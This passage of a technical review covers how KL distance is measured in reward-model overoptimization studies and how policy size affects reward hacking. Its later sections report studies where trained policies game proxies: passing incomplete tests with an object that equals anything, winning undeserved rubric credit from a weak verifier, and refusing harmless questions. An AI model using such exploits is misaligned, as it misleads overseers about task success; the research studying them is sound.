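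As a remedy, the researchers analyse periodically resetting the reference for the KL penalty to the most recent policy. A strong penalty can then protect coverage within each stage, while the policy still moves far from its starting point over many stages. In their illustration, which resets the reference every 100 steps, coverage keeps improving and the plateau disappears. However, resets make overoptimization curves harder to interpret because the penalized KL is no longer the distance from the starting policy. Anyone plotting that distance on the horizontal axis has to measure it separately.

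## How temperature and length change the measured distance

The measured KL distance depends on sampling temperature and response length as well as on the amount of optimization, so a peak at a larger distance may not mean that a policy can take more optimization before its quality falls. In simple examples, temperature and length add several nats, more than the 4.5 nats that a best-of-256 experiment covers in total.

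### When the best-of-n formula is exact

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n follows from the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ of the best response's proxy percentile u, which means that selection makes a response at percentile u exactly n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. The KL distance is the average log of this factor over the selected responses:

log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n over the selected responses.

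This argument assumes that every response has its own percentile, which requires that the same response never come up twice. OpenAI states the condition that the distribution has "no point masses", meaning that no response has positive probability. Strictly speaking, no language model with a length cap satisfies this. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, although much of the literature treats it as an equality.

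If a policy has two equally likely responses and the proxy prefers one, the best of two draws is the other response only when both draws produce it. The probability of the less preferred response therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The true distance is 0.75 · log 1.5 + 0.25 · log 0.5 = 0.131 nats, while the formula gives 0.193. As n grows, the true distance approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit. At temperature zero, the model always produces the same response, so selection changes nothing and the true distance is 0, but the formula still gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

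The formula's error depends on how often responses repeat. Beirami and colleagues bound it by 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and at each position the model chooses independently between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 1, the probability of identical draws is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the formula is almost exact. At temperature 0.5, it is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the error at n = 100 is at most 0.16 nats. At temperature 0.25, it is about 0.46, and the bound is too large to be useful. Shortening responses also makes identical draws more likely, as would fine-tuning that makes a model's responses less varied.

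Ties in the proxy score also make the formula overstate the distance, even if no response repeats. Mroueh derives the bound by comparing the distribution of the best reward with that of a single draw, and the bound is exact only if the reward varies continuously. If the proxy only marks responses as pass or fail, and half of them pass, best-of-n picks a random passing response once n is large. The distance is then 0.69 nats, as in the two-response example, no matter how varied the responses are. A judge model that grades from 1 to 10 causes a milder version of the same problem.

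### A better estimate

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the probability ε of the selected response under the starting policy. With q = (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws all miss this response, the estimate is

q · [log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/ε)

averaged over the selected responses. If ε is tiny compared with 1/n, then q is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the old formula. If ε is much larger than 1/n, q vanishes and the estimate becomes −log ε, the cost of always giving that one response. At temperature zero, ε is 1 and the estimate is 0, as it should be.

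In the two-response example with n = 10, the true distance is 0.685 nats, while the estimator gives 0.687 and the formula gives 1.40. The estimator does less well at n = 2, where it gives 0.179 and removes under a quarter of the formula's error. The estimate never exceeds the formula's value. The researchers conjecture that on average it never falls below the true distance either. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this conjecture, but the researchers have not proved it.

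In one deliberately difficult test case, a policy has five possible responses, and the one with the highest reward has a probability of 0.0001. The true distance levels off near 1.4 nats because selection keeps returning the second-best response, and it rises again only when n approaches 10,000. The formula already gives 3.6 nats at n = 100. The estimator follows the plateau on average, but individual estimates vary a lot because they depend on whether the rare response was sampled. With Google's Gemma 9B model and hand-picked prompts, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already a loose bound at n of about 20.

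The estimator needs an adjustment for pass-or-fail scores, because each response may have a tiny probability and the estimate would then match the old formula. Setting ε to the probability of the selected *score* fixes this, since if ties are broken at random, selection changes a response's probability only through its score.

Beirami and colleagues point out that published best-of-n curves are conservative, since the policy reached each reward at a smaller distance than the plot shows. This is reassuring when comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't help when comparing two temperatures. The formula gives both curves the same distance at the same n, while the true distance may be much smaller at the lower temperature.

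### Two reference points

"The starting policy" can mean two different policies when the sampling temperature T isn't 1. One is π_T, the policy that actually produces the samples. The other is π₁, the same weights at temperature 1. The distances of an optimized policy π from the two are related by

KL(π ‖ π₁) = KL(π ‖ π_T) + E_π[log π_T(y) − log π₁(y)]

The first part on the right is the *selection term*, the only part the best-of-n formula describes. The second is the *temperature term*. Before any selection, π equals π_T, so the selection term is zero and the temperature term is the whole distance between the two versions of the starting policy.

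A token with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has probabilities 0.941 and 0.059 at temperature 0.5, which puts it 0.081 nats from its temperature-1 version. A hundred such independent tokens add up to 8.1 nats:

| temperature | probability of the likelier token | nats from temperature 1, one token | nats from temperature 1, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.223 | 22.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.203 | 20.3 |
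| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.081 | 8.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.879 | 0.022 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.716 | 0.020 | 2.0 |

By the formula, reaching 8.1 nats through selection alone would take about 9,000 samples per prompt. But the 8.1 nats here involve no proxy, so they can't represent optimization against one, though they may well change accuracy. Temperatures above 1 also add distance, so two experiments on opposite sides of temperature 1 can have similar temperature terms but very different samples.

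Truncated sampling adds a similar term. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. If it keeps exactly 95% of the probability at every position, each token adds −log 0.95 ≈ 0.051 nats of distance from the untruncated policy, or about 13 nats over 256 tokens.

The temperature term changes with n because it is an average over the selected responses. In the 100-token example, a response made up entirely of likelier tokens contributes 16.3 nats to it, and each rare token lowers this by 1.4. Suppose the proxy gives higher scores to responses with many rare tokens, perhaps because they read as less generic, so that going from n = 1 to n = 16 raises the average number of rare tokens from about 6 to about 10. The temperature term then drops from 8.1 nats to about 2, while the selection term adds at most 1.8. The distance from π₁ therefore falls to about 4 nats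 as optimization increases, and a curve plotted against this distance would move left as n grows.

Computing the temperature term takes more than the probabilities of the sampled tokens at temperature 1. If p is the next-token distribution at temperature 1, a sampled token y contributes

(1/T − 1) · log p(y) − log Σ_v p(v)^(1/T)

and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops a sampling method for reasoning tasks, uses the same sum and notes that it is large where the model is confident about the next token and small where it is unsure. It therefore has to be computed afresh at each position.

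Lowering the sampling temperature isn't the same as raising whole-response probabilities to a power and renormalizing, so that shortcut can't be used to calculate the measured distance. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to what can follow each token. Suppose a response starts with A or B, equally likely, and A has one possible continuation while B has ten equally likely ones. Sampling at temperature 0.5 leaves A and B equally likely, whereas squaring the whole-response probabilities and renormalizing would give A a probability of 91%.

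### Distance adds up over tokens

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) expresses the KL distance between two policies as a sum over token positions. Each term is the KL divergence between the policies' next-token distributions, which include the choice to end the response, and the sum is averaged over responses from the optimized policy. A policy that differs from its start by an average of 0.02 nats per token is therefore 5.1 nats away if its responses have 256 tokens and 20.5 nats away if they have 1,024, so quadrupling the length doubles √KL.

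Best-of-n limits this growth only in its selection term, which can't exceed log n − (n − 1)/n at any length. The best of 1,000 responses is therefore at most 5.9 nats from π_T whether the responses have 50 tokens or 5,000, so the distance per token falls as responses get longer. The temperature term has no such limit. In reinforcement learning, the whole distance can grow with length because training changes the next-token distribution at every position.

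The same number of nats can mean different amounts of change per token, depending on the length of the answer. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. That would be 0.2 nats per token for a 50-token summary and 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer. There is no obvious reason to expect the true objective to peak at the same total for both.

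Treating KL per token as constant is a simplification. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) measured the divergence at each token position between a preference-trained Llama 3 8B model and the fine-tuned model it started from, using 1,000 instructions, and found that it was high in the early tokens and much lower later. When divergence falls like this, total KL grows more slowly than length. For example, if KL is 0.05 nats per token for the first 100 tokens and 0.005 after that, going from 256 to 1,024 tokens raises the total from 5.8 to 9.6 nats. This raises √KL by 29%, compared with 100% if KL per token were constant.

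Length can also change during a run. Gao and colleagues mention optimized policies that gave very long answers where short ones would have been better. The measured KL distance of such a policy increases even if its next-token distributions have stopped changing. A lower length cap at evaluation can only reduce the measured distance, since it removes terms that are never negative.

### Effects on α, β and the peak

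Suppose that two reinforcement learning runs have identical gold rewards at every step and identical KL per token, but that the responses in one are four times as long. Each KL distance is then four times as large and each d twice as large. In general, if every KL distance is c times as large, refitting the two formulas to the same gold rewards gives

best-of-n form: α′ = α/√c, β′ = β/c

RL form: α′ = (α + ½β log c)/√c, β′ = β/√c

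In the invented RL example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the peak was at 7.4 nats with a height of 0.82. With c = 4, α drops to 0.40, β drops to 0.15, and the peak moves to 29.6 nats, still with a height of 0.82. Anyone who uses β to measure how easily a policy overoptimizes would conclude that the long-response policy is half as susceptible, even though only the number of tokens has changed.

The temperature term changes a curve differently, because it adds to the distance instead of multiplying it. The invented best-of-n curve peaked at 4 nats. If it came from samples at temperature 0.5 with a steady temperature term of 8.1 nats, then plotted against distance from π₁ it would start at 8.1 nats, rise almost vertically, and peak at 12.1 nats. Neither formula can fit this, since both set the gain to zero at d = 0.

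Using the best-of-n formula at a very low temperature causes a third distortion. The samples hardly differ, so choosing among them barely changes the policy or the gold reward, but the distance given by the formula keeps growing with n. The resulting plot is a long flat line with α and β both near zero, which could be mistaken for resistance to overoptimization. To test that resistance, an experimenter would have to sample more varied responses.

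The choice of axis doesn't affect the peak's height, so if changing the temperature changes the height, it has changed the responses themselves. A shift only in the KL at which the peak occurs may come from how KL is measured.

### Temperature inside reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, temperature also enters the training algorithm. PPO and similar algorithms multiply the learning signal for each sampled token by the *policy ratio*, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that produced the rollout. If the rollouts use temperature T, both probabilities have to be computed at temperature T. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training agents that operate computers, specifies dividing the current model's logits by T and normalizing over the same tokens the sampler could choose from.

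Before the first update the two policies are identical, so every ratio should be 1. If the sampler returns probabilities at temperature 0.5 and the trainer computes them at temperature 1, the likely token in the example gets a ratio of 0.85 and the rare one 3.4. PPO commonly clips ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, so a rare token in a successful response would contribute no gradient.

Truncating the starting policy with top-p or top-k sampling makes the KL distance infinite if the optimized policy can produce a token that the truncated policy never could. Truncation also creates a mismatch between the policy that generates the samples and the policy being trained, which destabilizes training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight model, describes a fix, which is to record the tokens excluded during sampling and exclude them from the current policy as well.

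Sampling at one temperature and computing log-probabilities at another also distorts the KL estimate. Suppose training raises the likelier token's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 at temperature 1. Over 100 tokens, the KL divergence is 3.7 nats with both policies at temperature 1, or 2.9 nats with both at temperature 0.5. Sampling the rollouts at temperature 0.5 but computing the log-probabilities at temperature 1 gives an estimate of 10.8 nats. If training had instead lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.7, this mixed estimate would be −5.0 nats, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces early OpenAI code, reports that the code divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. In an informal test without this step, KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

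Rollouts from an older policy create another small error. DeepSeek's estimator corrects for them by multiplying each token's KL estimate by the policy ratio. DeepSeek's report describes the result as unbiased, which is true only for the choice of each token given the text before it, because that text also came from the older policy. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) notes that weighting each token only by its own ratio leaves the gradient of the RL objective biased, and the same reasoning applies to a KL estimate summed over a response.

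Papers also differ in whether they sum or average the KL penalty over tokens. *Let the Batch Decide* sums it, while DeepSeek's objective divides it by response length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) shows that with a fixed coefficient b, a summed penalty on a response of L tokens is as strong as an averaged one with coefficient bL. A summed penalty therefore restrains long responses more and favours short ones. As a result, two runs with the same published coefficient may end at very different distances.

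### What a study has to report

Readers can compare KL distances across studies only if they know the sampling temperature, any top-p or top-k truncation, and the length cap. These settings can differ between the rollouts, the responses used to train the proxy, and the final evaluation, so a paper often needs to report them separately for each. The word "temperature" may also be ambiguous. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses it for β in a soft version of best-of-n, which picks among the n responses with probability proportional to exp(β · proxy reward). At β = 0 the choice is random and the distance is zero for every n, so n alone does not determine the distance in this version.

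A study also has to identify the reference policy, including its temperature, and explain how it obtained the distance. For best-of-n, it has to state whether the distances come from the formula and how often responses or scores repeated. For reinforcement learning, it has to name the estimator and the temperature used to compute the log-probabilities.

Every point on the curve should be reported with the mean response length and whether the KL is a sum or an average over tokens. Mean length isn't always enough to convert a per-token average into a sum. If a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response each contribute 10 nats, the average of their per-token values is 0.055. Multiplying by the mean length of 550 gives 30 nats, three times the true average. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the drift in length when testing a correction to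 a reward model, and repeating the test with at least two reference policies. Both would be useful here too, since a peak that stays at the same KL distance for one policy and one length may not do so for others.

Most of this takes little extra work. Readers can convert a study's curve from one reference point to the other if the study publishes the length of each scored response and its log-probabilities at the sampling temperature and at temperature 1. If training has changed the weights, they need those log-probabilities under both the starting and the optimized policy.

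## Experiments that vary the size of the policy

Size is one of the easiest properties of the starting policy to vary because developers often release the same model in several sizes. A larger policy usually starts with better responses. It might also exploit a proxy's mistakes sooner, because it can produce more kinds of response that the proxy overrates or because it learns faster from the same rewards. In the experiments that report gold reward on a common scale, larger policies reach a higher peak gold reward. Results across all the experiments are mixed on whether larger policies overoptimize sooner, later or to the same extent.

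### Two GPT-3 policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both fine-tuned on the same human demonstrations and optimized against a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The larger policy performed better overall but gained less from optimization, most visibly under best-of-n. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Repeating the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

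This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger policy might peak at a much shorter distance, as happens with a smaller proxy, or might use the same number of training steps more efficiently.

In both of Gao and colleagues' formulas, the peak's location depends only on the ratio α/β. If two curves peak at the same distance but one gains less, its α and β must both be smaller by the same factor. The 6B curve is therefore roughly the 1.2B curve scaled down vertically. This could happen if the 6B policy's responses have a narrower spread of quality, since the upper limit on the gold gain shrinks in proportion to that spread.

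If the gap between proxy and gold gains stays fixed while the proxy gain shrinks, the gap becomes a larger share of that gain. In a hypothetical case, the small policy gains 1.4 in proxy reward and 0.8 in gold reward, and the large policy gains 1.1 and 0.5. The gap is 0.6 for both, which is 43% of the small policy's proxy gain and 55% of the large one's. By the capture index of Wang and colleagues, the larger policy therefore overoptimizes more.

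Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on earlier work that treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference. The starting policy is the prior, the proxy reward is the evidence, and the optimized policy is the posterior. On this view, a larger policy is a more accurate prior because it models the human demonstrations better, but both policies are updated on the same evidence, with the same errors. The researchers call this one possible hypothesis and did not test it. Their runs had no KL penalty, but they relate the explanation to those runs through their finding that a penalty acted like early stopping in their setup.

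The hypothesis explains the equal gap better than the equal peak location, because a better prior should also have better coverage, and coverage affects where the peak lies. But the shift might be too small to notice, especially if the curve has a flat top. In the three-kind example from the theory section, where exploits have a probability of 0.001, doubling the rate of good responses from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the best-of-n peak only from 2.7 nats to 2.1 and lowers the gain from 0.81 to 0.75.

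The researchers list the small number of policy sizes among their limitations and say that testing more might reveal trends they missed. They also held only the proxy's size constant, so it is unclear whether both policies were optimized against the same trained proxy or each against a proxy trained on its own responses.

### Smaller gains at larger scale

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found the same shrinking gains with much larger policies. They trained policies of 9B, about 32B and about 200B parameters from the GLM family, mainly with PPO, and measured accuracy on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. Gains also shrank with policy size when they used a 200B reward model.

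The percentages appear to be points of accuracy. In the paper's separate results for the 9B policy, PPO against the 32B reward model with four samples per prompt raised the average on these three benchmarks by 4.5 points, from 32.3 to 36.8.

This experiment shows how much policies gain from training but not where their performance peaks. The reward rose steadily during training, while accuracy on most reasoning tasks rose quickly and then levelled off without clearly falling. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models limit the larger policies' gains. A simpler explanation is that a policy that already answers more questions correctly has less room to improve. Hou and colleagues also scored each policy on its single most likely answer, so training that made an already correct answer more probable would not have raised the score.

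### Stories written for two kinds of judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) covers four policy sizes, and the effect of size depends on the judge. A *generative reward model*, or judge, is a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict instead of computing a score for each. The researchers trained *answer-only* judges, which output just the letter of the better response, and *thinking* judges, which write out their reasoning first.

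The task was writing short stories. The researchers made the gold judge by fine-tuning a 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair readers had voted for. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge then labelled other pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained the proxies on these labels. They used supervised fine-tuning for the answer-only proxies and reinforcement learning for the thinking proxies, so the two kinds differ in training as well as format.

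The researchers trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters by online direct preference optimization (DPO). At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for every prompt, and the proxy compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the trainer discarded the pair. Otherwise, it made the preferred story more probable relative to the other, with a frozen reference policy as the baseline. The pull towards that reference was equally strong for every policy size, although a separate sweep varied its strength.

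The gold judge compared stories from the training snapshots every ten steps for about 460 steps, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The researchers fitted the proxy's ratings separately, so the two scales have no common unit, and subtracting one rating from the other doesn't measure the gap between proxy and gold.

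With a 4B thinking judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies had their highest gold ratings near the end of training. The 4B policy peaked near step 320. The 8B policy had the highest peak of the four but began to decline first, near step 130.

Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating from its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell steeply, from 803 to 501. By the Elo formula, the gold judge would prefer the step-320 policy's story about 85% of the time.

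With a 4B answer-only judge, each larger policy reached a higher gold rating. The 4B policy peaked at step 420 and the 8B policy at step 450, close to the end of the recorded ratings. No lasting decline had set in by then, but one might have appeared in longer runs.

The choice of judge mattered more for larger policies. On a common gold scale, the answer-only judge's advantage over the thinking judge in peak rating was −35 points for the 0.6B policy, 113 for the 1.7B, 135 for the 4B and 302 for the 8B. The 95% interval includes zero for the 0.6B policy and runs from 158 to 573 for the 8B. Yet at every judge size, the thinking judge was more accurate on held-out pairs of human-written stories. Accuracy on human stories evidently didn't guarantee good judgment of stories from a policy that had trained against the judge.

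Gao and colleagues' two policies were 100 and 500 times the size of the 12M proxy, yet they peaked at almost the same distance. This is evidence against the idea that an 8B policy overwhelms a 4B judge simply by being larger.

A more serious doubt is that the gold judge may share the errors of the answer-only proxies, since it is also an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by the same method. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the gold peak had the same opening line, a possible sign of such errors. The researchers also had a much larger Qwen3 model compare peak stories from the two kinds of run for 4B policies. It preferred the story from the answer-only run in 42 of 80 comparisons, and in only 17 of 40 when the judges were 4B models. The continued improvement of larger policies under answer-only judges may therefore include some overoptimization that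 the gold judge can't detect.

Each combination also had only one run, and the ratings are noisy. Between steps 450 and 460, the gold rating of the 4B policy with the thinking judge dropped from 577 to 501. Over the same ten steps, the rating of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf thinking judge rose from 414 to 542. Because ratings can change this much in ten steps, the highest snapshot is only a rough guide to the peak. The difference between steps 130 and 320 is probably too large to be snapshot noise alone, but either policy could peak at a different step in another run.

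### Medical answers graded by a weak verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found much less difference between sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria a good answer should meet. A language model, the verifier, marked each criterion as met or not, and the proxy reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met.

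The size comparison used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, a cheap model that makes many grading mistakes. For the gold reward, a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so the proxy-gold gap comes only from the difference in graders. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed.

The researchers trained with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each rollout with others for the same prompt. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt, each up to 2,000 tokens long, at temperature 1. They used the same learning rate and KL coefficient for every policy size.

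The *exploitation rate* was measured every 25 steps on the criteria for which the policy had newly won credit from the verifier. It is the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel members reject. The rate started near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 percentage points over training for each. By the end of the 7B run, the panel unanimously rejected nearly two thirds of the new credit. The true rate of undeserved credit is probably higher, because a criterion is left out of the count if even one panel member accepts it.

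All three policies ended with similar proxy rewards, but the larger ones had higher gold rewards and so a smaller final proxy-gold gap. The exploitation rate still rose equally in all three. The two measures can differ because the gap includes everything the policy already did well before training, while the rate covers only what it has just learned to get credit for.

The gold reward was highest at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400 for the 32B. Step 400 was the final checkpoint of the 32B run, so its true peak may lie later. The other two runs ended at steps 475 and 450.

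These three numbers are weak evidence of any trend. They don't follow the order of the sizes, and the curves are nearly flat around their peaks. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward, which came at or near the end of each run, would have reduced gold reward by between 0.45% and 1.81%. For the 32B policy, the gold reward at step 325 was within 0.13% of that at step 400. A new seed could easily move the peak of such a flat curve, and Mahmoud and colleagues had the computing budget for only one run per setting.

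Some curves fall far enough to make the peak easier to locate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains policies with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on rubrics and tests them on questions from a different source. In one medical run, the gold score peaks at 31.2% around step 240 and then drifts down to about 28%, while the proxy score climbs to 72%. In the corresponding science run, the gold score falls 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

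A better verifier changed the results far more than a larger policy did. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7B policy with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as verifier, its exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. They also tested both 7B policies on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Training with the strong verifier raised the score until about step 350, after which it held steady.

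### Exploits that take skill

The clearest case of larger policies hacking more comes from programming. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the gold measure. They left three loopholes in the proxy tests. One lets a program pass by returning an object coded to count as equal to anything, including the expected output. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

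At the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the 1.5B policy's solutions, 48% of the 7B policy's and 65% of the 14B policy's. In the 14B run, the gold-test pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the proxy pass rate rose to 86%.

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold. They also asked each model about a fixed set of hacks, to see whether it could explain why the hack fails the task, why the tests would accept it, and how the trick works. At the end of training, the 1.5B model fully explained 10% of the hacks, the 7B model 62% and the 14B model 78%. A policy can only be rewarded for exploits it produces, so if the 1.5B policy almost never writes one, training has little to reinforce. A very small ε delays the fall in the three-kind example for the same reason.

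The threshold lies somewhere between 1.5B and 7B. Most of the increase in explanation score from 7B to 14B may come from instruction tuning rather than size. The 7B score in the size comparison matches the paper's figure for the base model, while the 14B figures match the main run, which used an instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned 7B model scored 74%, close to the 14B model's 78%. The researchers list a 32B model among those they trained, but their size comparison stops at 14B.

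### Exploits that take less skill than the task

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), larger policies hacked less. The policies were Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, and they had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The simplest proxy reward depended only on whether the response was a refusal and whether the question was labeled harmless or dangerous, so the content of an answer had no effect on it. A larger model in the same family then judged whether each response was hacking, such as an unnecessary refusal or a generic answer.

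With this proxy, the hacking rate was 42.6% for the 2B policy, 33.2% for the 4B, 19.1% for the 8B and 18.3% for the 32B. A better proxy, which also compared each response with a reference answer, lowered the rate at every size, to 25.5% at 2B and 11.9% at 32B.

The reward values may explain this. Refusing a dangerous question scored +3 points and answering it −3, while answering a harmless one scored +1.5 and refusing it −1.5. The training set had 415 harmless questions and 234 dangerous ones. Ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition, a policy would average about +0.12 points by refusing everything, −0.12 by answering everything, and +2.04 by refusing only the dangerous questions. A policy that can't tell the two kinds apart therefore does better to refuse everything than to answer everything, but one that can tell them apart can score much higher.

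In the programming experiment, the exploit took skill and the policy often could not find the honest solution. Here the blanket refusal takes no skill, and a more capable policy can give better responses. Size plausibly raises or lowers hacking depending on whether it makes the exploit or the honest solution easier, although neither paper tested this directly.

The downward trend in the image experiment is limited evidence about the effect of policy size, because the hacking rate counts poor responses whether or not training caused them. The rate therefore partly reflects the weakness of the small starting policies. The trend mostly disappears when quality is compared with each policy's own fine-tuned starting point. With the better proxy, the average change in quality on a ten-point scale was +0.21 at 2B, +0.48 at 4B, +0.01 at 8B and +0.22 at 32B. With the simplest proxy, the judge scored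 the trained 32B policy below its starting policy on 54.9% of questions, even though the trained policy had the lowest hacking rate of the four sizes.

The training algorithm also affects how hacking changes with policy size. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test in which one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and most other responses lost 1. As the policy grew from 2B to 8B parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and at 67% to 68% with RLOO, but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO. An experiment that used only DAPO would have suggested that larger policies hack less, which the RLOO results don't support.

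### Why the results differ

| experiment | policy sizes | proxy | gold measure | effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B, 6B | learned reward model | larger reward model | smaller gain; same peak KL and gap |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | learned reward model | benchmark accuracy | smaller gain |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6B to 8B | thinking judge | learned 32B judge | earlier peak by step at 4B and 8B |
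| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6B to 8B | answer-only judge | learned 32B judge | higher gold rating; no clear fall |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B to 32B | rubric with weak verifier | same rubric, three-model panel | higher gold reward; equal rise in exploitation |
| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5B to 14B | incomplete tests | complete tests | more hacking |
| Yao and colleagues | 2B to 32B | rules about refusals | larger image model | less hacking |

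Some of the disagreement may come from measuring the peaks differently. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL distance, while the peaks of the thinking-judge and rubric runs are known by training step. Plotted against steps, Gao and colleagues' 6B policy would have peaked later than their 1.2B policy, whereas in the thinking-judge runs the larger policy peaked first. Suppose that √KL grew in proportion to steps in the thinking-judge runs, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty. If it grew at the same rate for the 4B and 8B policies, the 8B policy peaked at about a sixth of the 4B policy's KL distance. If both peaked at the same KL distance, √KL grew about two and a half times as fast for the 8B policy. The KL records from those runs are not reliable enough to rule out either possibility.

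The choice of gold measure can even change whether training appears to have helped. For Mahmoud and colleagues' 7B medical policy trained with the strong verifier, three judge models using the rubric chose the trained policy over its starting policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models gave an overall judgment without the rubric, they chose the starting policy on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer and less accurate. A size trend measured with one of these gold rewards may not appear with the other, and nobody has compared the two across policy sizes.

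Most of these trends also rest on a single training run per size. Some have confidence intervals, but these cover the choice of evaluation prompts or comparisons, not variation between training runs. This matters most for peak locations. Seed differences are unlikely to explain a rise in hacking rate from 8% to 48%, but they may well explain a peak that moves from step 250 to step 200.

### Which comparisons are fair

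Comparisons within one experiment are fairest when every policy is optimized against the same trained proxy and scored with the same gold measure, on a scale that preserves differences in starting score. Peak gold scores are then directly comparable. Larger policies reached higher gold ratings with both kinds of story judge and higher gold rewards in the medical runs. This is the most consistent effect of size, but it reveals little about overoptimization, because a larger policy can score higher at every point on the curve and still lose more after its peak.

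Gao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both found that the *gain* shrinks as the policy gets larger, despite using very different models and gold measures. The changes in quality that Yao and colleagues measured with their better proxy show no clear trend. The larger story-writing policies were rated higher, but they may also have started higher, so their ratings don't contradict a shrinking gain.

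Peak *locations* are comparable between policy sizes only if the experimenter measured each policy's KL at the same temperature and with similar response lengths. Gao and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it covers only two sizes. Step numbers from different papers, such as step 130 of the story runs and step 250 of the medical runs, can't be compared.

Hacking rates from different papers are not comparable either, because the papers define a hack differently. In the programming experiment, a hack is a solution that passes one set of tests but fails another, while in the image experiment it is any output that a judge model labels as a hack. The direction of the trend within each paper is still informative, as long as the starting policies' hacking rates are known.

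Even in a perfectly controlled size experiment, a larger policy differs from a smaller one in its starting quality, in how much its responses vary, in the exploits it can produce and in how far it moves per step, and any of these could change the curve. To separate size from starting quality, an experimenter could stop the larger model's fine-tuning early, so that both policies start at the same gold reward, and then optimize both against the same fixed proxy. If the curves still differed, starting quality alone could not be the reason.

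## Experiments that vary supervised fine-tuning and the starting checkpoint

Stopping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) early lowers the starting policy's quality and also changes how varied its responses are and how closely they resemble the reward model's training data. Any of these could alter the gold reward curve. Most SFT experiments vary at least two of them together, and few measure a gold reward separately from the reward they optimize.

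### Average quality and spread

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three checkpoints with different amounts of fine-tuning on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Each model gets either one attempt per problem or K attempts, where one correct attempt is enough. The entropy column shows how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

| fine-tuning | training loss | entropy | solved in one attempt (%) | solved in K attempts (%) |
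|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
| moderate | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
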